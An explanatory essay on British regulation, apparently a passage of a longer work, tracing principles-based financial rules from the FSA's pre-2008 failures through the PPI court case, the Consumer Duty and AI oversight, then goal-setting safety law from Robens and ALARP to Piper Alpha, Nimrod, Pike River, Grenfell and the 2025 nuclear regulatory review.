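Understaffing and political pressure probably mattered in Britain too. In June 2005 the FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, wrote to assure the prime minister, Tony Blair, that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that American regulators devoted to banks of similar size. Turner saw the letter as typical of a time when officials worried about imposing "unnecessary" burdens on British firms. But more supervisors would not necessarily have been enough, since large American banks also needed rescuing.

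### Was the FSA principles-based enough?

Black concludes that the FSA was arguably not principles-based enough. It asked retail firms to prove that they achieved the right outcomes, but did not supervise the soundness of big banks in the same way. Ford also thinks the crisis does not discredit principles. She blames regulators who stopped questioning the industry and let principles-based regulation slide into self-regulation.

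Some of Ford's arguments do not fit the British failures very well. She points out that many of the worst problems began with complex securities sold outside the public markets, and with firms that acted as banks without being regulated as banks. But Northern Rock and RBS were ordinary banks under the FSA's full supervision. She also says that principles-based regulation, properly understood, includes a capable and sceptical regulator. This definition makes it hard to count any failure of supervision against principles-based regulation, but a government choosing between approaches has to consider the regulator it is likely to get.

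The critics and Black describe different parts of the same approach. Before the crisis, the FSA applied two of the practices that Black associates with principles to the big banks. It gave managers more of the responsibility and examined their internal systems. It did not press the banks on outcomes the way it pressed retail firms. So the critics are right that the FSA trusted managers too much, and that this trust is part of what many people mean by principles-based regulation. But the FSA kept the Principles after 2008 while withdrawing that trust, so the text of the Principles had not forced it to defer to managers.

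It is less clear that applying principles more thoroughly would have saved the banks. The FSA was at its most demanding in retail markets, and even there the results were disappointing. Langton (2009), in *UK review of global banking regulation calls for changes to supervision*, quoted Adam Phillips, acting chairman of the Financial Services Consumer Panel, as saying that bank charges, mortgages and the selling of PPI showed that the FSA did not have retail regulation under control either.

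Ford proposes three conditions for better regulation. Regulators need enough staff, information and expertise to challenge firms' models. They need to understand how complexity affects markets, and should consider bright-line rules for matters such as capital. They also need more independence from the industry and a wider range of people, to avoid groupthink.

Groupthink is a particular danger with principles because the people who apply a word like "adequate" decide what it means. One of the FSA's Principles required RBS to maintain adequate financial resources. If FSA officials had asked in 2006 whether the bank was complying, they would probably have concluded that it was. RBS was operating within capital rules that experts around the world considered sound, and most of those experts believed the financial system was stable.

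## Why did British financial regulation return to principles after 2008?

British regulators never repealed their principles, and they returned to relying on them after 2008. Sants wanted to replace the "principles-based" label in 2009, but the FSA was still using the label in 2010, when it relied on its Principles in a dispute with the banks over payment protection insurance (PPI). The banks took the FSA to court and lost. The FSA's successors have since added broader duties for senior managers and for firms that serve the public.

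### What the banks argued about PPI

The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles customers' complaints against financial firms, upheld 89% of PPI complaints in the year to March 2009. In August 2010 the FSA told firms how to assess complaints about past sales and listed common failings, many of which it linked to the Principles. The British Bankers' Association (BBA) asked the High Court to declare these measures unlawful. In *British Bankers Association, R (on the application of) v The Financial Services Authority*, the judge, Ouseley (2011), set out the BBA's two main arguments.

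The first concerned customers' right to sue. By law, a customer could sue a firm for breaking an FSA rule unless the FSA had exempted that rule, and it had exempted the Principles. The BBA argued that firms therefore could not owe customers compensation for breaching a Principle.

The BBA's second argument was that a firm that followed the FSA's detailed rules on selling insurance had met its obligations on the subjects those rules covered. The FSA had adopted the rules after consultation and an analysis of costs and benefits, and firms had designed their staff training and sales procedures around them.

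Suppose a customer borrowed £2,000 to pay in advance for five years of PPI, then repaid the loan after one year. A proportionate refund would be £1,600, but many policies returned less. The detailed rules required the seller to provide a written summary of the policy, including any significant and unusual limitations, and to tell the customer that it was important to read it. The FSA's list went further by treating it as a failing if, in a sale made mainly in conversation, the seller did not either explain the refund terms aloud or point them out and give the customer time to read them.

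### Why the court sided with the FSA

Ouseley rejected the first argument because the exemption removed only the right to sue. The Ombudsman had a separate legal duty to decide what was "fair and reasonable in all the circumstances". It could consider regulators' guidance and good industry practice, even though customers could not sue over those either. Ouseley thought the Ombudsman would break the law if it ignored the Principles.

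He thought the BBA's second argument reversed the relationship between the Principles and the detailed rules. The Principles always apply, and the rules set out how they apply in particular situations. He agreed that the FSA's list added to the detailed rules on refunds, but found this lawful because those rules did not cover how to conduct a spoken sale. The FSA accepted that it could not use a Principle to contradict a specific rule.

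The FSA gave examples of the gaps the BBA's approach would leave. No specific rule stopped a firm from selling PPI to someone it knew could never claim on it, or stopped a firm that gave no advice from selling a policy that cost more than it could ever pay out. The BBA replied that the Principle requiring integrity would still cover the worst cases and that the FSA could write more rules. Ouseley was not persuaded, and did not think the FSA should have to regulate every point in detail just because it had made specific rules about some of them.

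The judgment also confirmed that both the FSA and the Ombudsman interpret the Principles. In Ouseley's view, the Ombudsman could order compensation based on a Principle even if the FSA could not have relied on it, provided the Ombudsman gave adequate reasons. A firm could therefore correctly predict how the FSA would interpret a Principle and still lose a complaint before the Ombudsman.

Karen Brown's trade magazine article, *Precedent set for how 'priciples-based' regulation*, called the precedent controversial because it allowed the FSA to apply high-level principles retrospectively. The FSA's handbook had always warned that the detailed rules did not exhaust the Principles, so firms knew that the Principles applied to them, but they had less warning of what the Principles would require in a particular sale. The BBA's lawyers pointed to a 2006 complaint that the Ombudsman rejected because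 the paperwork disclosed the refund terms. In a later case, the Ombudsman found against a firm whose summary had described the terms in the way the industry and the FSA had agreed. The Ombudsman denied that it had changed its approach.

It is unclear how many cases depended on the Principles. The Ombudsman's lawyer said it had never upheld a complaint on the Principles alone against a firm that had followed the specific rules, despite making tens of thousands of PPI decisions. Ouseley was less sure, because the decisions he saw did not analyse which rules the firm had followed. But one of the specific rules required firms to take reasonable steps to communicate clearly and fairly, so many firms would probably have lost even without the Principles.

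### How much firms repaid

The banks decided not to appeal, and the FSA told them to get on with handling complaints and paying redress. Fountain Court Chambers' *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the estimated cost of the FSA's measures at £1.1 billion to £3.2 billion. Firms paid £38.3 billion from January 2011 to the end of 2019, according to *Monthly PPI refunds and compensation*, published by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

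The total is about twelve times the top of the estimate, but the estimate covered only the effect of the FSA's measures. The total includes all PPI redress, some of which firms would have owed without those measures. According to the FCA, monthly payments rose from £28.6 million in April 2011, when the court gave judgment, to a peak of £735.3 million in May 2012. The timing suggests that the judgment changed what firms did, although customers were also making far more complaints. Jones (2020), in *FCA publishes final PPI complaints report*, gives a total of over 32.4 million complaints.

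Companies that handled customers' claims took between £3.8 billion and £5 billion of the first £22.2 billion paid out, according to BBC News' *Claims management firms take quarter of PPI payouts*.

Even payments on this scale did not clearly improve sales practices. The National Audit Office's *Financial services mis-selling regulation and redress* reported no clear reduction in mis-selling in the data its staff could see, such as customer complaints. The law limited their access to the FCA's information about firms, and complaints can concern sales made years earlier, so this is weak evidence that nothing improved, though it does show that the regulator could not demonstrate success.

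### Making named people responsible

Redress comes from the firm, so the managers who approved the sales may lose nothing. After the crisis, Parliament created the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from 2016 and later to most other financial firms. It has three main parts:

- Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for.
- If the firm breaks a requirement in one of those areas, the regulator can punish the manager personally. It has to prove that they did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take.
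- The firm must certify at least once a year that staff in certain other important jobs are fit to do them.

The duty to take "reasonable steps" is open-ended, much like the Principles, but the firm has to say in advance who holds it. This can deter neglect. When a dozen executives share responsibility for a sales bonus, each can assume that someone else has checked whether it encourages mis-selling. An executive named in the document has a reason to ask and is better placed to demand an answer.

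The same duty encourages managers to keep records for their own protection. Suppose two managers must each approve software that decides loan applications. One spends an afternoon going through fifty refusals with the engineers, finds a fault and has it fixed, but writes nothing down. The other commissions a long report from a consultancy, has a committee note it in the minutes and approves the software unchanged. If customers suffer harm three years later, the second manager will find it much easier to prove that she took steps, although the first did more to protect them.

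Some records are useful because they show a successor why the firm made a decision and make it harder for managers to deny knowing about a problem. But if a regulator mainly asks for minutes and reports, firms will produce more of them. The regulator could learn more by asking what a manager changed after seeing the evidence, such as whether she delayed a launch or rejected a supplier.

The regime makes it easier to establish who was responsible, but it does not fully solve the problem the FSA faced with the directors of RBS, because an executive who followed common practice can still argue that doing so was reasonable.

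### The Consumer Duty

In July 2023 the FCA's Consumer Duty took effect for products on sale to the public. It added a twelfth Principle: "A firm must act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers." Three general rules, which the FCA calls cross-cutting, apply in every area of a firm's retail business. A firm must:

- act in good faith towards retail customers
- avoid causing them foreseeable harm
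- enable and support them to pursue their financial objectives.

More specific rules then cover four outcomes:

| Outcome | What the firm has to consider |
|---|---|
| Products and services | Whether the product meets the needs of the customers it is meant for |
| Price and value | Whether the price is reasonable for the benefits |
| Consumer understanding | Whether customers get information they can understand and use |
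| Consumer support | Whether customers can get help, complain or leave without unreasonable obstacles |

The Duty gives firms more structure than an instruction to treat customers fairly, but firms still need judgment to interpret most of its important words. Under the Duty, a firm selling the PPI policy that costs more than it could ever pay out would have to explain how the policy could offer fair value, even if it disclosed every term. The earlier dispute over PPI was largely about what sellers had told their customers.

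Firms also have to monitor their customers' outcomes, and their boards have to review the results every year. This could expose harm that nobody has complained about, but it could also produce the kind of reports that firms compiled for Treating Customers Fairly, which Sants came to consider less useful than mystery shopping.

The FCA published long, non-binding guidance with the Consumer Duty rules and later added examples of good and poor practice. Customers cannot sue a firm just for breaching the Duty, but the Ombudsman can take the Duty into account when deciding complaints, for the reasons Mr Justice Ouseley gave about the older Principles.

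The FCA has since begun to remove older detailed rules. In July 2025, it relaxed a rule that generally required mortgage lenders to give advice if they spoke with a borrower. That rule was easy to check, but it discouraged lenders from answering simple questions. Lenders now have more freedom, though the Duty still requires them to recognise when a borrower needs help, and they no longer have a clear procedure to point to if a borrower complains.

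### Complaints about caution and cost

In June 2025 the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee criticised the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) for a "deeply entrenched culture of risk aversion", quoted in Linklaters' *House of Lords Committee finds the FCA and PRA have a deeply*. The committee linked this culture partly to the repercussions of the financial crisis, according to HFW's *House of Lords report on the regulators' secondary international competitiveness and growth*.

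Officials can also act defensively. An official who approves a new product may get the blame if it harms people, while hardly anyone will notice the benefits lost if she delays it. Parliament tried to correct this in 2023 by giving both regulators a secondary objective to support growth and international competitiveness.

Some of the committee's concerns date back to the PPI case, in which the regulator and the Ombudsman both interpreted regulatory requirements. Credit Connect's *Committee report warns of risk aversion among financial regulators* (2025) reported that the committee asked the FCA and the Ombudsman to interpret these requirements consistently. Insurance Journal's *Regulators Are Harming UK as a Financial Center, Lords Warn* (2025) quoted the committee's warning that, after large awards over car loans, foreign firms feared a "regulatory penalty attached to investing in the UK".

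A fear of this kind can affect investment even if it is exaggerated, but it does not measure the cost of compliance. Professional Paraplanner's *Regulators must address "deeply entrenched" culture of risk aversion* (2025) reported the committee's finding that people "perceived" the burden of compliance to be disproportionate. To measure that burden, researchers would need to know what firms spend because of a particular requirement, what they would have spent anyway, and how much harm the spending prevents. PPI redress is also a poor measure of what firms spend on compliance staff or paperwork, because it is mostly money they returned to customers.

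### Do existing principles suffice for AI in finance?

British regulators have not written a separate rulebook for AI in finance. The FCA told MPs that its approach remained technology-neutral, principles-based and outcomes-focused, according to BCLP's *AI regulation in financial services*. One reason is that AI is evolving faster than traditional regulation, as the FCA's chief executive said in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026). A rule about one kind of chatbot might be out of date before it took effect, while the Consumer Duty applies whether a person or a chatbot gives the answer.

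MPs challenged this approach in January 2026 in the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026). Sagar's *Regulators and govt are 'not doing enough' to manage AI risks* (2026) reported their finding that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI while the authorities took a "wait-and-see approach". The committee wanted the FCA to publish detailed guidance by the end of the year on consumer protection and on senior managers' responsibilities. It also called for stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks caused by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026).

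The Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA all rejected the "wait and see" label (Financial Institutions News, *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism*, 2026). Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) summarises their replies. The Treasury said firms already had to manage AI risks under existing rules. The Bank pointed to its 2023 principles on how banks should manage their models, which were written to cover AI too. The FCA pointed to its 2024 explanation of how the Consumer Duty and the Senior Managers regime apply to AI.

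Firms disagree about how much more clarification they want. In its submission *FCA review into the long-term impact of AI in retail financial services*, the industry body TheCityUK asked for targeted clarity on how existing duties apply to particular uses of AI. Some of its members favoured non-binding examples, while others wanted the FCA to clarify only where there was evidence of a problem.

The FCA published examples on 19 October 2026, including 20 short case studies. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes some of the findings. Some firms assumed that their AI tools produced clear text and did not test whether different groups of customers understood it. One firm that used AI to reword its replies to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of customers, who found it clearer. Other firms started using AI tools before deciding who would oversee them,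 so staff had no clear way to raise problems.

These examples come from the FCA's own work with firms, so they are better evidence of behaviour than complaints or predictions. They show that some firms did not test their products despite open duties, but not how common the failures were or whether detailed rules would have prevented them.

The examples could also become an unwritten rule. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the examples create no new regulatory expectations and that firms should decide what is proportionate. It still advises firms to review their policies against the examples and be ready to explain their approach if the FCA asks.

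More guidance for individual firms would not deal with risks that they share. If ten banks use unrelated models to detect fraud, and each model fails on 1% of days, all ten will almost never fail together. If the banks all buy the same model because it is the best available, fraud detection will fail at all ten on the same 1% of days, even though each bank made a reasonable choice. The Mills Review, which the FCA published in July 2026, raised this problem. It concluded that the principles-based framework was a credible foundation but that officials could not keep supervising firms only one by one, according to Mondaq's *FCA's Mills Review Charts A Course For AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*.

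This part of the Treasury Committee's case is stronger than its request for guidance. The committee asked the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would bring them under a separate regime. In April the Treasury was still gathering evidence but expected to make its first decisions that year. The Bank was working with foreign authorities on simulations of AI trading systems that might all buy or sell at once.

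The FCA's duties also apply only to the firms it regulates. Many people now ask general-purpose chatbots about their money, but The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that only 40% of consumers realise they have no recourse if they act on the advice. The FCA has asked AI providers to add clear disclaimers. It also plans to review which activities it regulates, according to Mondaq's *Report Issued By The Mills Review* (2026).

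## Do goal-setting safety regimes work, and how do they fail?

A bank can repay customers it has mistreated, as the firms that missold PPI eventually did. Safety regulators have to influence what firms do before an accident, because nobody can repay people who die in an explosion. Britain has relied mainly on goal-setting regulation to do this since 1974, and New Zealand copied the model. The two countries' records are a longer and harsher test of open-ended duties than anything in finance.

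### Why Britain moved away from detailed safety rules

For more than a century, British governments responded to workplace accidents by adding rules for particular industries, machines and substances. In 1970 the government appointed a committee to review these rules, chaired by Lord Robens, who also ran the National Coal Board, the state-owned mining company. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) traces how officials' wish to tidy up the law in the 1960s grew into a far more fundamental re-examination of the state's role.

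The committee reported in 1972 that Britain had too much safety law. According to History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens*, it found nine main groups of statutes with nearly 500 sets of regulations beneath them, and thought much of the detail irrelevant to the real problems. New factory regulations took an average of five years to get from first draft to law, and in one case fifteen. *Self‐regulation and Health and Safety* lists the counterproductive mass of law as the first of three main defects the committee identified. In a debate on the report, recorded in Hansard's *Safety and Health at Work*, a member of the House of Lords complained that hardly any layman could pretend to understand the system, even though managers and workers needed to be personally involved in safety.

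The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 introduced broad duties instead, although many of the older rules stayed in force for years. The Act requires employers to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". A new body, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), enforced it.

Work-related deaths fell from over 1,000 a year in the early 1970s to around a tenth of that. HSM's *Lesson in safety* (2022) credits the new approach, though its writer is from NEBOSH, a safety-training body that exists because of the reform. The Act probably helped, but Britain also closed most of its coal mines and much of its heavy industry in the same period, so the fall in deaths is weak evidence of how much it helped. The article also acknowledges critics of the Robens report, including the author Patrick Kinnersly, who said it was a "dangerous myth" that accidents would disappear if everyone just pulled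 together. Managers and workers may want different things when a precaution slows production.

### How much safety is "reasonably practicable"?

The usual answer comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal said that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. According to a passage of the judgment quoted by HSE, the greater the risk, the less weight these should have. An employer can leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk. Safety professionals describe this duty as reducing risks to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.

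UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline industry body's draft summary of HSE's views, turns this into a formula. A precaution is not worth doing if

cost / benefit > disproportion factor

The factor is at least 1 and rises with the seriousness of the risk. Some invented figures show how it works:

1. A chemical plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would kill ten people. A new valve would halve that chance over the plant's remaining 20 years.
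2. The valve would prevent 10 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.01 deaths on average. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, roughly the value the Treasury uses, the benefit is £20,000.
3. The valve costs £100,000 but saves £30,000 in maintenance. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* tells its inspectors to subtract such savings, so the net cost is £70,000.
4. The cost is 3.5 times the benefit.

The valve would be required under a factor of 10, but not under a factor of 3 or a factor of 1, which is an ordinary cost-benefit test. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, the report of a UK government taskforce (Fingleton, 2025), firms and officials in the nuclear industry have used a factor of 10 where the risk is barely tolerable and 1 where it is already very low. The same valve could therefore be compulsory at one plant and optional at another.

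The example leaves out damage to property and the environment, and including it would make the valve easier to justify. In practice, it is harder to know which factor a court would use. HSE acknowledges that the courts have given no authoritative guidance on how to decide whether a cost is grossly disproportionate. SHP's *Legislation and proportionality* adds that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, decided 25 years before the Act existed. In 2011 a Supreme Court judge called the gross-disproportion test "an unjustified gloss" on the words of the law.

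The Act also requires an employer prosecuted by HSE to prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable. This gives the plant's managers a good reason to analyse the valve carefully, but an equally good reason to fit it without any analysis and keep proof that they did.

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

Regulation of oil and gas platforms in the North Sea remained more prescriptive until the Piper Alpha disaster. On 6 July 1988, the platform's day shift removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance and covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leak-tight. The night shift did not know this. When the other pump failed, they started the first one, and gas condensate leaked out and exploded. The fire killed 167 people, many of whom were sheltering from the smoke in the accommodation block.

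Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, reported in 1990. The Department of Energy had inspected the platform the month before the disaster, but he found its inspections too superficial to be much use as a test of safety. The inspectors looked at a sample of equipment and did not discover that the system for handing over unfinished work between shifts had broken down. Cullen also thought many of the regulations imposed particular solutions, had fallen behind the technology and encouraged operators to put compliance ahead of safety.

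Piper Alpha had fire pumps, so it would have passed a simple check for them. But the crew had switched the pumps to manual because divers were working in the sea and the intakes could have sucked them in. After the explosion, nobody could reach the controls to start the pumps.

Cullen recommended that every operator should have to produce a safety case, an idea that researchers have since proposed for AI systems. Under regulations made in 1992, an offshore operator had to show that:

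- its management system was adequate to comply with the law, and it had arrangements to audit that system
- it had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident
- it had evaluated the risks and taken steps to reduce them to ALARP.

Cullen also wanted proof that workers would have a safe place to shelter during a fire and a way to escape. Safety-case requirements like these are a form of management-based regulation.

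HSE took over offshore safety from the Department of Energy, which had also been responsible for encouraging oil production. HSE specialists assess each safety case, and an operator cannot legally run a platform until HSE has accepted the safety case for it. The operator remains responsible for safety after acceptance. Inspectors then visit to check that people on the platform follow the safety case, and the operator must review it regularly.

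Britain used specific rules as well as goals after Piper Alpha. In 1989, before Cullen had finished his inquiry, the government required operators to fit emergency shut-off valves to the pipelines connected to their platforms. Gas from burst pipelines had fed the fire, so officials knew which measure they wanted and didn't need to wait for each operator to work it out.

### What happened to offshore leaks

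HSE tracks leaks of oil and gas, any of which could lead to a disaster. Serious leaks became much less common between the 1990s and the late 2000s. HSE reported 61 "major" and "significant" leaks in 2008/09, the lowest number up to then, and 85 the next year.

The rise from 61 to 85 leaks could be due to chance, which makes annual counts vary. If leaks occur independently, the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of about √(61 + 85) = 12. The increase of 24 is twice that, and chance alone would produce a change this large about one year in twenty. The increase is worth investigating, but one year's count, good or bad, is not enough to conclude much about safety cases.

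The longer decline is more encouraging, but its cause is also hard to establish. Safety cases were introduced alongside a new regulator and new shut-off valves, at a time when the industry was badly frightened. Reporting rules changed in the 1990s, and production fell after 1999. The platforms also got older, which would tend to increase leaks. Every operator in British waters had to produce a safety case, so there was no comparison group.

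Foreign accidents do not settle the matter either. Supporters of safety cases often cite the 2010 Deepwater Horizon explosion, which killed eleven people in American waters, where the law was more prescriptive. But Australia already required offshore safety cases in 2009, when an oil well at the Montara field off its coast blew out and leaked for more than two months.

The British evidence is consistent with safety cases having worked well offshore, and the mechanism is plausible. An operator that has to ask what would happen if an explosion destroyed its control room may find a problem that no inspector with a checklist would have looked for. But the exercise only helps if the operator wants to find such problems.

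### How a safety case turns into paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft of a type in service since 1969, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, had completed the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence only about two years earlier.

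Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the accident for the government and published a scathing report in 2009. The aircraft's design had put fuel and heat close together for decades, and he thought the safety case had been the best chance to discover the danger. But the people responsible assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a document to complete.

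His account shows how several organisations can each rely on work that nobody has done properly:

1. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job.
2. The ministry's project team did not check the work carefully and misjudged the hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft.
3. QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser, gave its approval without properly reading the reports.

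The ministry could show that it had commissioned a safety case from the company that knew the aircraft best and had hired an independent adviser. Such evidence protects a defensive manager, but he could learn almost nothing from it about the hot pipe.

Safety cases may be particularly vulnerable to this because they argue for a conclusion. An engineer asked to show that a plane is safe will tend to collect reasons why it is, and to spend less time examining the fuel system than an engineer asked to find ways the plane could catch fire. Haddon-Cave proposed calling the documents "risk cases". He wanted them to be short, easy to understand, and produced in-house by the people who used the equipment.

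The Nimrod case came from the military, where the ministry commissioned, used and largely regulated its own aircraft. HSE's offshore assessors, by contrast, worked outside the companies they assessed. But outside assessors can also encourage paperwork if operators write safety cases mainly to satisfy them. Fingleton found that nuclear safety cases had become so long and complex that firms needed to return them to their original purpose as documents for operators.

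### Goals without enough inspectors

In 1992, New Zealand passed a law based on the Robens model. The country dropped much of its detailed mining law and broke up its specialist mines inspectorate, but it did not produce all the regulations and codes of practice needed to explain what the new general duties meant for underground mines.

On 19 November 2010, methane exploded in the Pike River coal mine and killed 29 men. The Royal Commission that investigated found that staff had reported methane at explosive levels 21 times in the 48 days before the explosion. The company was new, had never run another mine and was under financial pressure to produce coal. It had put the main ventilation fan underground, where an explosion could disable it.

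The country had just two government mines inspectors at the time. They visited Pike River but did not have the time or support to examine its management systems thoroughly, and the Department of Labour assumed that the company was obeying the law. The Commission concluded that the department should have stopped the company from extracting coal until its health and safety systems were adequate.

A one-sentence rule against putting a main fan underground would have needed only one visit to enforce. A strong inspectorate could also have objected under the general duty, but this was much harder for two inspectors with no detailed code to cite, because they would have had to show that an unusual design was unsafe, against a company that had paid consultants to develop it.

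### Goals without adequate guidance

New Zealand's building law failed in a similar way, but more slowly. From the early 1990s, a national code required walls to keep out water adequately and left builders free to choose how. Many built houses with plaster-like cladding, narrow eaves or none, and untreated timber frames. Rain got behind the cladding, could not drain away, and rotted the timber. In 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected and that repairing them would cost around NZ$11.3 billion.

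The meaning of "adequately" is clear here, since a wall that rots within a few years has obviously failed. But the local councils and builder-paid private certifiers who approved designs had to predict that failure, and neither had good information about how the new materials would behave together. Even the official guidance eventually accepted untreated timber. By the time the damage was visible, some of the builders had gone out of business, leaving many homeowners with nobody to sue for breaching a duty about outcomes.

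The Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people on 14 June 2017, had more to do with how firms used guidance. English building regulations required external walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", taking account of the building's height. Grenfell was 24 storeys tall, and its new cladding had a plastic core that burned fiercely. The public inquiry found in 2019 that the walls did not comply. The goal was clear enough, but designers, builders and inspectors had concentrated on the government's guidance for meeting it.

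The guidance set a fire rating for the cladding's surface. A panel with a thin metal skin could get that rating in small tests even if its core was highly flammable. Another passage restricted combustible insulation and "filler material" in tall buildings, but people in the industry disagreed about whether this included a panel's core. A manufacturer could sell a dangerous panel by citing its surface rating.

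This resembles the creative compliance that McBarnet found in tax and accounting, except that it involved non-binding guidance instead of a rule. But in its final report in 2024, the inquiry also found outright dishonesty by manufacturers, some of which had manipulated tests or misled customers about the results. It found that the government had known about weaknesses in its guidance for years and failed to correct them.

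In 2018 the government banned most combustible materials from the outer walls of new tall residential buildings. It later required those responsible for occupied high-rise blocks to produce a safety case report. Because of the ban, nobody has to argue about one well-understood danger, and preparing the report is supposed to uncover others, such as a fire door that residents wedge open.

A goal-setting regime therefore depends partly on clear, up-to-date guidance. The UK government's *Reclaiming health*, a 2011 review by the risk scholar Ragnar Löfstedt, called approved codes of practice a vital part of the British system, especially for small firms, but found some out of date and others too long, technical and complex. A small firm without a safety department will probably do what the code describes, so an old mistake in the code can spread through a whole industry.

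### When operators do far too much

Britain's nuclear industry may have the reverse problem. A taskforce led by Fingleton, an economist and former head of the UK's Office of Fair Trading, reported in November 2025 that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. He blamed regulation for much of this, but not all.

Fingleton's diagnosis closely matches defensive compliance. He wrote to the prime minister that the system punishes failure but cannot reward success, that people use complex procedures to protect themselves, and that "excellent" adherence to a process can excuse poor results. The British Safety Council's *A new path for nuclear* likewise describes an industry that pushes ALARP to its limit because the perceived consequences of a nuclear failure are so severe.

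The taskforce's best example is a target for the radiation that a nuclear site may give a member of the public each year in normal operation. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety regulator, derived it like this:

1. HSE's guidance treats a one-in-a-million chance of death each year as "broadly acceptable".
2. The standard model of radiation risk assumes that harm increases in proportion to dose, however small the dose, at 5% per sievert.
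3. One in a million divided by 5% is 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts (mSv).

The average person in the UK receives about 2.7 mSv a year, almost all from natural sources and medical procedures. A single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv, four times the target. The legal limit for public exposure from such work is 1 mSv a year.

Inspectors were meant to use the target to decide when to stop asking for improvements, but Fingleton found that both firms and inspectors treated such targets as levels to reach. The ONR's guidance also describes them as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", although defenders of the system say the target isn't binding because of its intended use. In 2006 officials lowered some of the targets because average doses in the industry had fallen, even though estimates of the risk had barely changed. Firms that did better than required were therefore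 helping to tighten the standard for everyone.

### What the extra caution buys

One case study concerns the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a design already in use abroad. During its British assessment, the designers added expensive filters to two ventilation systems. The filters reduced radiation exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal limit.

The filters' benefit can be estimated from the figures in the taskforce's report. If the legal limit is 1 mSv, the filters cut a person's annual dose by 0.0001 mSv, and their annual risk of a fatal cancer by about five in a billion. Even on the generous assumption that 10,000 people received the full benefit for 60 years, the filters would prevent about 0.003 deaths, worth £6,000 at £2 million per death. With a disproportion factor of 10, ALARP would justify spending only £60,000. The international body that sets radiation standards warns against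 adding up deaths from very small doses, because the uncertainties are so large, but the true benefit would have to be many times greater to change the conclusion. The case study does not give the filters' price, so we can't calculate exactly how disproportionate they were.

In the same assessment, some inspectors objected to how high the design lifted its spent fuel. They cited a 30-centimetre limit at Sizewell B, an existing British plant with a fundamentally different design. One alternative would have needed a 230-metre ramp. The ONR accepted the original design after a long and expensive argument. Established methods of controlling a risk, which the industry calls "relevant good practice", are supposed to help a firm show that it has done enough, but here inspectors applied one plant's solution to a different problem.

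Most firms do not argue for that long. Suppose an extra filter costs £5 million, and disputing it would delay the project by three months at £4 million a month. The company saves £7 million by giving in, even if it is certain to win. Other firms may then see the filter as established good practice. Much of the industry also faces little competition, so the cost tends to fall on electricity customers and taxpayers.

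Firms sometimes rule out an option because they expect the regulator to object, without checking. One company told the taskforce that it had not used modular manufacturing, which could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because the regulator would not have liked it. The regulator said that the company had never asked. Firms that do push back can benefit. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, saved about £94 million and nine months by arguing for more proportionate earthquake protection at a new building.

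### The fish at Hinkley Point

The most famous figure in the taskforce's report is £700 million for measures to protect fish at Hinkley Point C, a nuclear plant under construction in Somerset. Fingleton reports that these would save 0.083 salmon a year, or one every twelve years, and at most several hundred fish of other species.

The fish protection measures are weak evidence about goal-setting safety law, because they come from planning and habitats law. The courts have interpreted the habitats rules as requiring assessments to remove all reasonable scientific doubt about harm to a protected site. The rules include no test of reasonable practicability, so a developer cannot refuse a measure by showing that it costs too much for what it achieves. If anything, the measures are an example of what happens without the "reasonably practicable" part of ALARP.

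Carbonez (2026), in *Britain Rethinks Its Nature Protections to Unlock Nuclear Development*, reports that many environmentalists think critics have used selective examples to scapegoat regulation for nuclear delays and overspending. Alexa Culver, an environmental law specialist, instead blames a shortage of resources at the regulators. The two explanations are compatible, since an official too overworked to study a proposal properly has good reason to ask for more.

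The taskforce's evidence on safety also has weaknesses. It did not publish the sources for its case studies, partly so that people could speak openly, so the case studies are hard to check. Its job was to find ways to build faster without reducing safety, so it looked for excessive caution rather than for cases where caution had prevented harm. Its strongest figures are about tiny doses in normal operation. They do not show that Britain is too careful about preventing a meltdown, where the harm would be vastly greater and the probability is much harder to estimate.

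### How the government responded

The UK government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle and promised to carry them out by the end of 2027. Its detailed plan, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), makes one important change to the taskforce's proposals by keeping the gross-disproportion test and defining it in legislation. Fingleton wanted to replace that test with one based only on whether a precaution was proportionate. The valve in the earlier example might then no longer be compulsory even at the riskier plant. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, pointed out that replacing the test would have important effects well beyond the nuclear industry.

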